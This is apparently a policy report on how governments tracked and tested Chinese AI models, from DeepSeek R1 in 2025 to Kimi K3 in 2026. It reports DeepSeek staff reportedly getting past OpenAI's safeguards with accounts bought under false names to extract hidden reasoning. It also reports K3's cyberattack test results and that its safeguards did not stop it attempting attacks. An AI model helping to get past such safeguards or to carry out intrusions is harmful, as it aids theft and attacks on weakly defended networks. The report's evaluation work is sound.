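Published CAISI reports are the easiest American evidence for an ally to use, because any government can read them. Britain also helps produce some of this evidence. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). British involvement makes errors less likely, but it also means the report isn't an outside check on CAISI's work.

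American companies brief allied governments and give some of them access to models. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. This access helps defenders see what Chinese models may be able to do several months later. A company can also tell an allied government about attempts to copy its models, but the ally can't easily check the logs.

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, which grew out of a 1946 agreement between Washington and London. Japan, South Korea and EU countries rely on other, mostly narrower arrangements. How much any of these allies receives about Chinese developers is secret. Washington can stop sharing quickly, as it did with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025.

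An ally that receives a secret American report may see only the conclusion. It might read that a developer has 50,000 restricted chips without learning whether the figure came from an intercepted message, a customs record or an informant. A matching figure from Japan or Australia may come from the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile germ-weapons laboratories relied heavily on a false story from an informant codenamed Curveball. German intelligence controlled him, and American analysts couldn't question him themselves.

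### How much does the dependence matter?

The United States has its own reasons for how it describes Chinese AI. After the joint test of Kimi K3, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the resulting report CAISI's and cited it as evidence of American leadership. A British official might instead have concluded from the same results that a model with downloadable weights was now better at hacking than any before it.

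Some allies also bear the costs of policies that rest on American assessments. Washington has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, which costs Dutch and Japanese companies sales. Much of the evidence available to the Dutch government on whether the restrictions are holding back Chinese models comes from the US government, which asked for them, or from American companies that support them.

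Withheld results could do more harm than slanted reports, because an ally can dispute a report it has read. If CAISI found that a Chinese model had overtaken American ones at some dangerous skill and the White House kept the result private, an ally might not know to investigate. CAISI's recent halt in publishing and the plan to move senior officials to the White House make this more likely, though neither proves that anyone has suppressed a result.

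One argument for accepting dependence on American assessments is that anyone can repeat a test of an open-weight model. CAISI and UK AISI have already reached similar results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. If CAISI had badly misjudged the model, Britain, Japan or a university could have shown it within weeks. That possibility should discourage exaggeration even when nobody repeats the test. Having every ally duplicate CAISI's work would also be wasteful.

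This argument is convincing for downloadable models, as long as some allies keep enough skilled testers to check important results. It doesn't apply to closed Chinese models, smuggled chips or anything an intelligence agency learned in secret. The EU's powers could fill part of that gap, but only for models on its market and only if the developers answer truthfully.

Allies could also rely more on one another. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, wanted closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The EU also backed a proposal from Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If Britain, Japan and the EU divided the work, one could test hacking while another tested biology, and all three could compare their results with CAISI's. They would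 have to trust one another with secret test questions, and they would still need American models to measure how far China lags.

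## Why did DeepSeek surprise governments in early 2025?

Allies that rely on the US government for news of Chinese AI also miss whatever it misses, and it seems to have missed something important in January 2025. That month, DeepSeek released a model that was about as good at mathematics and coding as the best model OpenAI was selling to the public. Eight days later, the White House was still working out what this meant for national security, even though DeepSeek had shown the public an early version of the model two months before the release.

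### From V2 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was one of China's biggest owners of AI chips before ChatGPT existed. By mid-2022 it had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many A100s. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023.

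DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 and charged so little for it that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices. On November 20 it put online a preview of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, on September 12. DeepSeek reported that its preview scored 52.5 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, against 44.6 percent for o1-preview, and said it would publish the weights later. About a week after DeepSeek's preview, Alibaba released QwQ, a reasoning model with weights that anyone could download.

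DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. It published R1's weights and a paper on the model, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for o1. Also on January 20, Chinese state television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang.

The wider world took almost a week to react. On Sunday, January 26, DeepSeek's free app reached first place in Apple's American app store, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). On Monday, Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17 percent, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. The fall took roughly $600 billion off the company's value. Investors worried that if DeepSeek could train a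 good model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer expensive chips.

DeepSeek had published the low cost of V3's official training run, $5.576 million, a month earlier, and Nvidia's shareholders had ignored it. The main change over that weekend was that many more people heard of DeepSeek.

### How good were V3 and R1?

DeepSeek's R1 paper compares V3 and R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

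| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Easier mathematics problems | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real programs | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

V3 doesn't reason at length before answering, so it was fairer to compare it with OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o, than with o1. But the comparison with o1 mattered for anyone trying to forecast R1. An analyst who judged DeepSeek by V3 alone would have put it far behind o1 in mathematics, and would have been wrong when R1 came out 25 days later.

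R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and software, a little behind in science and far behind at recalling facts. It also didn't match OpenAI's best model, o3, a successor to o1 that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released to the public.

R1 came 130 days after o1-preview but only 46 days after the full o1, so how quickly DeepSeek had caught up depends on which release one counts from. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used the longer interval. On January 28, the day after the market fell, he called R1 "basically comparable" to a model from about four months earlier and gave a sensible estimate of America's lead, three to six months (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*).

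### Who was surprised?

Politicians and officials mostly said that DeepSeek had surprised them, or behaved as if it had. On January 28 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council was "looking into" the implications, and that Trump saw DeepSeek as a wake-up call for American industry. Meyer (2025) ran under the headline *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

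Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked reporters that week, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" R1's weights had been online for about a week, so anyone with suitable servers could have begun testing the model. Warner may have known more than he could say publicly, but his question doesn't suggest that anyone had briefed the committee on R1 in advance.

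OpenAI's account is the most informative because it includes a forecast. Katrina Mulligan, who worked on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials, said in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior officials at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and DeepSeek appeared about five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025).

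OpenAI was right about the timing, but it hadn't expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese. Mulligan called this a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. An official who left that briefing thinking about Google or Anthropic would still have been shocked in January, even with a good forecast of the timing.

Some people who work in AI were not surprised. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence and technology, met the university's AI researchers a couple of weeks after the panic and found that none of the faculty had been surprised, because they had been following DeepSeek for years. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough* (2025), she adds that DeepSeek did surprise the CIA, but gives no source. Her colleague Elizabeth Economy describes a similar meeting in California, where people from AI companies had expected DeepSeek's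 rise but some of the China specialists hadn't.

This seems to contradict Mulligan, but the two accounts may be compatible, since someone could know that DeepSeek had an excellent team and still not expect it to reproduce o1 before every American rival did.

Professed surprise is also fairly weak evidence that officials were actually surprised. Leavitt used the occasion to say that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands". A former official who had received a warning and done nothing would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Members of Congress who already wanted tighter export controls or more research funding could use a shock to argue for them.

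Almost all of this evidence is American. Allied governments' first public actions, such as the Italian regulator's questions to DeepSeek, concerned personal data, so they don't show whether anyone in the British or Japanese government had expected a model like R1.

### What could governments have known before January 20?

| Source | What existed | Who had it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
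| Direct contact | No known contact between DeepSeek and a Western government | Nobody, as far as is known | Everything |
| Published papers | Reports on V2 and V3 | Anyone | R1's final scores |
| Models | Weights for V2 and V3, and R1's preview online | Anyone | R1's weights |
| Intelligence | Unknown | The agencies | Unknown |
| American companies | OpenAI's estimate of its lead, and signs of copying | The companies and a few officials | Which rival would catch up first |
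| American government tests | Tests of o1, but no published test of a DeepSeek model | The US AI Safety Institute | An independent view of DeepSeek |

Public material was good enough for a useful warning. By late December 2024, an analyst could have known that DeepSeek's preview beat o1-preview at competition mathematics, that DeepSeek had since trained a much larger base model and used an R1-series model to improve V3, and that it had promised to publish weights. Together, these facts suggested that a downloadable Chinese model of roughly o1's ability would arrive in early 2025. They gave no indication of the exact release date, January 20, or that the app would overtake ChatGPT in Apple's store.

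Even so, this is easier to see in hindsight. DeepSeek could have exaggerated its claims about the preview, and without the weights, testers could check them only through DeepSeek's own servers. In 2024, Western and Chinese commentators also focused more on six well-funded start-ups that the Chinese press called the "AI tigers", a group that included Moonshot and Zhipu but not DeepSeek.

The Cipher Brief's article lists earlier signs. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its interest in artificial general intelligence and its new 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. DeepSeek's home city also ran China's largest scheme of "computing vouchers", worth up to about $34 million a year to model developers. SemiAnalysis's work was a better sign than the office or the vouchers because it was about DeepSeek's actual models.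 An office that size could belong to almost any start-up, and the vouchers would have pointed to every AI company in the city.

Zegart's research shows how much a small team can learn from public papers. A research assistant used AI tools to trace the people credited on five DeepSeek papers and found information on 201 of 223. More than half had trained only in China. The group was also experienced, and its median researcher's citation record compared well with those of the researchers credited on an OpenAI paper. Zegart's team did this work after R1's release, but an agency could have started on the earlier papers in 2024.

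American testers had a different advantage, because they had already examined the model DeepSeek was trying to match. On December 9, 2024, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said the AI Safety Institute's voluntary tests had included an OpenAI system released the week before, which was o1. The institute could have compared DeepSeek's preview with o1 on some public test questions. If it did, it never published the results. Its successor, CAISI, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models eight months after R1's release.

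Microsoft had linked heavy use of OpenAI's service to DeepSeek in 2024, which was another sign of work in progress but gave little idea of how good the result would be.

### The Pentagon's downloads

According to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star, US military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their work computers in autumn 2024. Security teams raised no concern because they didn't realise the code came from China. In late January 2025, staff connected to the chatbot on DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days before the Pentagon's network agency moved to block it.

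The Cipher Brief says that Pentagon employees had "accessed the chatbot" in the autumn, and concludes that at least some national security staff knew what DeepSeek could do. But Bloomberg reported only downloads of code in the autumn, based on one unnamed person, and use of the chatbot only in January. People download software for many reasons, and a programmer who liked a free coding model wouldn't necessarily mention it to an intelligence analyst.

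But if the report is right, parts of the American government had DeepSeek's work on their machines months before the White House took an interest, and the people responsible for checking didn't know it was DeepSeek's.

### What kind of failure was it?

A government can fail to see something coming in at least four ways:

- No collection: nobody gathers the relevant information.
- Collection without analysis: somebody has it, but nobody works out what it means.
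- Analysis without warning: analysts understand it but don't tell decision-makers clearly or in time.
- Warning not heeded: decision-makers receive the warning and do little about it.

It is hard to believe that intelligence agencies collected nothing on DeepSeek, since so much of the information was public. They may still have missed particular secrets, such as R1's test scores during training or the number of restricted chips DeepSeek had. The agencies' records on DeepSeek remain classified, so outsiders can't say what they had collected.

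The explanation with the most public evidence is that governments had collected information about DeepSeek but not analysed it. Tim Fist, who directs work on emerging technology at the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, gave this explanation in testimony to a House subcommittee on April 8, 2025. He pointed out that DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips was known, yet its impact "caught Washington off guard", much as Huawei's phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip had in 2023 (Fist, 2025). Washington's first reaction therefore depended on DeepSeek's own description of its models.

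Fist blamed a shortage of people in government with the expertise to read such papers. The median federal scientist or engineer was over 45, while many of the people building frontier models were in their twenties. Fist wanted a dedicated team, perhaps at NIST, that would predict the abilities of unreleased models from papers, code and other clues, interpret Chinese chip specifications, and combine its findings with what intelligence agencies and American developers knew.

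A team like that would probably have spotted R1, because its members would have tried the preview in November and read the V3 report in December. It is less clear that they could have foreseen R1's "impact", to use Fist's word. Its effect on the stock market depended on investors' beliefs about chip demand, and machine-learning experts have no special insight into those.

The Cipher Brief's article puts more of the blame on priorities and organisation. It argues that the intelligence agencies still devoted most of their effort to traditional security threats, so a civilian start-up with no direct military role would rank low. It proposes expanding the small office for economic security and emerging technology, under the Director of National Intelligence, into a centre that could produce its own analysis, plan collection and deal with private companies. It also recommends a yearly public assessment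 of important technologies.

Its most practical complaint is that analysts had to get through heavy bureaucracy before talking to their counterparts in American companies, because the agencies treated such conversations as intelligence collection. If Stanford professors and people at AI companies already knew how good DeepSeek was, analysts might have learned more from a few telephone calls than from an expensive interception programme. But OpenAI did talk to senior officials, and it was wrong about who its closest competitor was, so analysts would need to ask academics and chip researchers as well as the leading developers.

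The article's best guess is that the agencies did initial research on DeepSeek but didn't tell senior officials what it had achieved. It bases this on the surprise those officials professed. The inference is plausible, but it takes the officials at their word, and outsiders can't tell whether the agencies never wrote a report or the officials never read it.

The timing would also have made a warning easy to miss. V3 came out between Christmas and New Year, and R1 on the day of the US presidential inauguration. A report written in early January would have gone to officials who were about to leave, and their successors might never have seen it.

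American officials and advisers were already alarmed, in general terms, about competition with China in AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence. On January 18 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported a warning from Jake Sullivan, the departing national security adviser, that the next few years would decide whether America or China won the AI race. Buchanan had also discussed competition with China at length in the December interview, which CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) records in full. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned DeepSeek, which had put a preview of R1 online less than three weeks earlier.

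That silence is weak evidence, because Buchanan was there to discuss the administration's record and may have avoided naming companies. But Buchanan also said American companies were building the technology "almost exclusively at this point in the United States", which suggests what the White House assumed. The administration could have been worried about China in general without knowing which company to watch.

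There is better evidence that the government acted too slowly on a warning, although that warning was about chips. The export controls of October 2022 were meant to cut China off from Nvidia's best products, but Nvidia quickly adapted its chips to meet the new limits. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It didn't close the gap until October 2023, and in the meantime Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800s that DeepSeek says it used for V3.

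Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called DeepSeek "an export control failure", according to The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025). They blamed corporate lobbying for the delay in acting. In their view, acting on what officials already knew would have helped more than better intelligence about DeepSeek.

### Was there much to be surprised about?

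Many AI researchers thought the reaction was overblown. CSIS argues that DeepSeek's performance and costs followed trends the industry had known about for years, as developers got more out of each chip. Fist disliked the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States, whereas Fist estimated that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind the best American work.

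The claim about costs can be checked roughly with Fist's own numbers. Fist compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability that had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier, and puts V3's training cost at about a tenth of such a model's. The cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Over eight months, that trend alone would make a model cheaper by a factor of:

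4^(8 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.5

So V3 was about four times cheaper than the trend predicts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic got a closer fit in an essay that January, by allowing about a year between the models and treating V3 as somewhat weaker than Claude, which was worth another factor of two:

4 × 2 = 8

A tenfold saving is close to the trend, so whether V3 was on trend or clearly ahead of it depends on assumptions that outsiders can't verify, including how much computing Claude needed. Either way, much of the saving that amazed investors was ordinary progress.

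Many investors also wrongly compared the $5.576 million cost of a single training run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. Martin Vechev, a computer scientist, called the figure misleading, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*.

Cheaper training didn't reduce demand for chips, either. After R1's release, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than the year before. Amazon's rental price for Nvidia H100s rose as customers rushed to run DeepSeek's models. Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered by the time CSIS published its study.

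These are good reasons to think the market overreacted, but they don't fully excuse governments. A trend can show roughly when somebody will build a cheaper model, but not who will build it. CSIS agrees, and says the real surprise was that the work came from a Chinese company whose staff had trained almost entirely in China. American policy also assumed that chip controls would stop Chinese developers from keeping up with the trend. If DeepSeek kept up anyway, that was important news for the officials in charge of the controls.

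Observers disagreed about what DeepSeek's progress meant. In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) collected reactions from colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, including Rush Doshi, who described two camps. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips and that export controls would matter more as models grew. The "hypers" thought the controls were a mistake because DeepSeek had either evaded them or overcome them through innovation. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls. Both camps needed to know how many chips DeepSeek had, but nobody outside the company could tell them.

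### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek. It called the company a "profound threat" to American security and concluded that DeepSeek appeared to have built its model with stolen American technology and restricted American chips.

The committee cited an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Other accounts at the time gave 50,000 or 20,000, but all three figures go back to SemiAnalysis and count different sets of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted an earlier estimate by SemiAnalysis's founder of at least 20,000, split between H100s and H800s. The 50,000 figure adds 30,000 H20s, and the 60,000 figure also includes 10,000 older A100s.

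| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted". That may be true, but a chip restricted in April 2025 could have been legal when DeepSeek bought it. By SemiAnalysis's figures, only the 10,000 H100s must have been obtained in violation of American rules, and those figures came from anonymous industry sources.

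V3 is designed to work around the H800's slow connections, which supports DeepSeek's claim to have used those chips. As CSIS points out, the company could still have had H100s for other work. DeepSeek's silence about H100s doesn't show whether it had any, because admitting to owning them would mean confessing to a breach of American law.

The committee's evidence from Singapore is weaker than it looks. It reported that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But the charges were for fraud, and the headline of the Reuters article it cited said only that the media had linked the case to Nvidia's chips. The committee also noted that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales but less than 2 percent of its shipments. Nvidia said the sales figure recorded where it billed customers, many of which were subsidiaries of American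 companies. Smuggling through Singapore may well have happened, but the gap between the two figures can't show how much.

### How much did it spend, and did it copy?

Figures for DeepSeek's spending differ widely because they measure different things. The lowest, $5.576 million, covers a training run. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.63 billion covers everything DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent on servers, and the committee's figure of $420 million is High-Flyer's initial funding for DeepSeek. DeepSeek has never published what it spent on all the research behind V3 and R1, which would settle the argument about its efficiency.

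The committee had new evidence on distillation. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and said DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under false names. OpenAI normally hid o1's full reasoning from users, so extracting it would have taken deliberate effort.

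The committee didn't publish the logs, however, and its main witnesses were DeepSeek's competitors. It also used the word "unlawful", but the evidence it published was only of a breach of OpenAI's terms of service. CSIS cites a law firm that found it unclear whether the remedies for such a breach would adequately protect OpenAI.

CSIS found the case for distillation quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. This is suggestive, but the models could also have learned it from ordinary web pages. DeepSeek later gave web pages as the source of any OpenAI text in its data.

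CSIS had also warned against treating DeepSeek's success as merely theft and propaganda. University researchers had already reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and American companies were adapting its techniques, but the committee's report says little about this work. An official who read only the report could reasonably conclude that avoiding another DeepSeek meant guarding American models and chips more closely, and might not think to read the next Chinese paper.

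The committee made some recommendations about surprise. It criticised the government's "piecemeal" approach and asked the Commerce Department and other agencies to track China's progress towards highly advanced AI, including the most important researchers, data centres and smuggling networks. It also wanted contingency plans for a sudden Chinese advance. Fist had made many similar proposals to another House committee the week before, but put more weight on hiring people who had built advanced AI models themselves.

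## Were governments better prepared for Kimi K3 in 2026?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, fifteen months after the House committee asked for contingency plans against a sudden Chinese advance. British and American testers published their first results within a week, far sooner than anyone had for DeepSeek's R1. But there is no public sign that any government had expected such a good Chinese model that month.

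### The release and the reaction

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The company said K3 could take in a million tokens of text at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reports that Moonshot built the model for long coding jobs, office work and complex reasoning.

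Early outside rankings supported much of this. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Arena's text leaderboard, where users vote on answers, K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and that this lead might now be gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The gap was roughly that small on Artificial Analysis's index, but still four or five months on Epoch AI's.

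Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also more cautious. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that K3's benchmark scores were exceptionally strong but that the model was somewhat brittle. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so his opinion isn't neutral. By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth place on Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It dropped because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models.

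### What the joint assessment found

On July 23, a week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. They used ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser, and "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. The more precise ExploitBench scores below come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

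| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Attacks that could run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target and so take over the program. K3 failed to achieve this all 41 times, so its whole score must have come from easier steps, such as crashing the program. If the tasks are a fair sample, K3's true success rate at arbitrary code execution could still be as high as about 7 percent.

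The single completed network attack is harder to interpret. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Suppose it really is 10 percent. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would then succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

Real attackers would rarely get 20 attempts, since a company might notice the first few. The simulated network was also deliberately built with a route for the attacker, which presumably explains how K3 could finish it without being able to build the hardest browser attacks. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once somebody had given it a way in. Four closed models that were already public had completed the network before K3.

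K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off, as they had in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak ExploitBench results. That would make sense if American models refuse to show a developer distilling them how to build exploits. But Moonshot may also have trained K3 on less security material than its American rivals used, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

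### The limits of a one-week test

Both tests measured hacking ability, so the results could neither confirm nor refute the claim that K3 had nearly caught up in general ability. A model can match Opus 4.8 at office work and still be far behind at breaking into browsers.

The institutes also estimated an overall hacking score, using CAISI's usual statistical method. Other models' scores drew on several kinds of hacking task, but K3's came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error. The institutes said that the way K3 was hosted had limited which tests they could run. The weights weren't due out for another four days, so the testers couldn't download them from a public site as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. If somebody else controlled the server, the testers would have had good reason to keep most of their secret questions off it, but they didn't say whether this was the problem.

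GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21 percent in the one CAISI had finished two weeks earlier, with a stated error of about one point. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. It is small beside a gap of 44 points, but it is a reason not to compare K3's score too closely with scores from the earlier assessment.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless cited the results as proof that the United States still led in frontier AI as a whole. Six days earlier David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, had called K3 "concerning" and warned that America was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Each man picked evidence that helped his case. Sacks, who was arguing for light regulation, relied partly on K3's first place in a ranking of web page coding, while Lutnick,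 who was praising American companies, relied on two hacking tests. Neither the ranking nor the hacking tests are enough to judge who is ahead in AI.

### From release to assessment

The table counts the days from each model's launch to CAISI's first published assessment of it.

| Model | Launch | Assessment published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
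| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 (with UK AISI) | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | None listed by early December | – |

Governments publish much sooner than they did in 2025, but most of the improvement had already happened by the end of that year. Since then CAISI has usually taken about a month, with K3 the exception. The wait for GLM-5.3 was back to 34 days, or about 20 counting from the release of the weights, and NIST lists no assessment of K3.1 Pro.

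The 253 days for R1 also overstate how slow the testers were. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department and now works at the think tank CNAS, saw the American institute test R1 within a week of its release. Remler writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the results then sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the report was slightly out of date when it came out, because DeepSeek had just released V3.2, which CAISI hadn't tested.

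If Remler is right, American testers could already assess a Chinese model in a week in January 2025, and the main change by July 2026 was that their superiors let them publish sooner. Faster publication is still a big improvement for an ally without a private channel to Washington, but it could easily be reversed. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned the month K3 came out, after three months in the job. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked Lutnick in August to explain reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments.

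The K3 assessment was less complete than a slower one would have been, but it came out before attackers could download the weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day of the launch, whereas Moonshot gave 11 days' notice, and the institutes published their assessment after seven. That left defenders four days to read an official estimate of K3's hacking ability before the weights were due. Moonshot's early announcement made this possible without either government having to predict anything.

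### Did any government expect K3?

Public evidence suggests American officials expected a weaker model. In June, Sacks put America's lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After R1, he had estimated three to six months. CAISI had put the lag at about eight months in May. On that estimate, a Chinese model launched in July should have matched an American one from about November 2025, but K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks old. It's unclear how wrong the forecast would have been, because CAISI's tests usually show a longer lag for Chinese models than Artificial Analysis's index does, and CAISI hasn't published K3's results on its full set of tests.

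The day after the K3 launch, NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a careful account of a model that Moonshot had just overtaken.

British testers didn't predict K3 either, at least in public. UK AISI's July study of open-weight models mentioned K3, but only after Moonshot had announced it. The institute also sensibly warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether future open-weight models would match the big jumps in hacking ability seen in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

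The closest thing to a warning came from outside government. In June, Remler (2026) wrote in *Red Lines* that a Chinese model too weak to hack by itself early in the year could become able to by the end of it. Six weeks later, K3 completed its simulated network attack. But Remler didn't name a model or a month, and a warning that something could happen within half a year is fairly hard to get wrong.

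*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that K3 surprised many people in Washington. As with R1, this is weak evidence about what the agencies knew. After the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand, and had distilled Fable 5 to build K3. If American intelligence knew about the Thai clusters before July, it had a sign that Moonshot was training something large, but Kratsios's statement doesn't show when the government found out.

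The timing also limits how much Moonshot could have gained from copying Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot would have had at most about six weeks with the public version before launching K3. That may be enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to build one from scratch. Even an analyst who noticed the copying campaign might have learned about K3 only weeks before everyone else.

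Governments were better prepared in one respect. Many officials had barely heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, but by July 2026 anyone who followed Chinese AI would have known of Moonshot. CAISI had tested the company's K2 Thinking model, and Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of distillation. However, officials lacked an estimate of how good the next Kimi model would be and when it would arrive. Fist wanted a standing team of experts to make this kind of forecast.

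### An assessment within 72 hours

*Red Lines*, which came out a month before K3, contains the best-known proposal for speeding up assessments. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of a major Chinese model. Any classified parts should be ready within 96 hours for the American government and, where appropriate, its allies. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The department would announce in advance which ones it planned to test.

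Each assessment would test at least three things that CAISI tested in 2025: whether outsiders can hijack the model when it works as an agent, whether jailbreaks get past its safeguards, and how much it repeats Chinese government talking points. Remler thinks CAISI could do this if the commerce secretary ordered it to. Remler also asks Congress for $10 million to $20 million a year for the work, which is at least as much as CAISI's entire budget.

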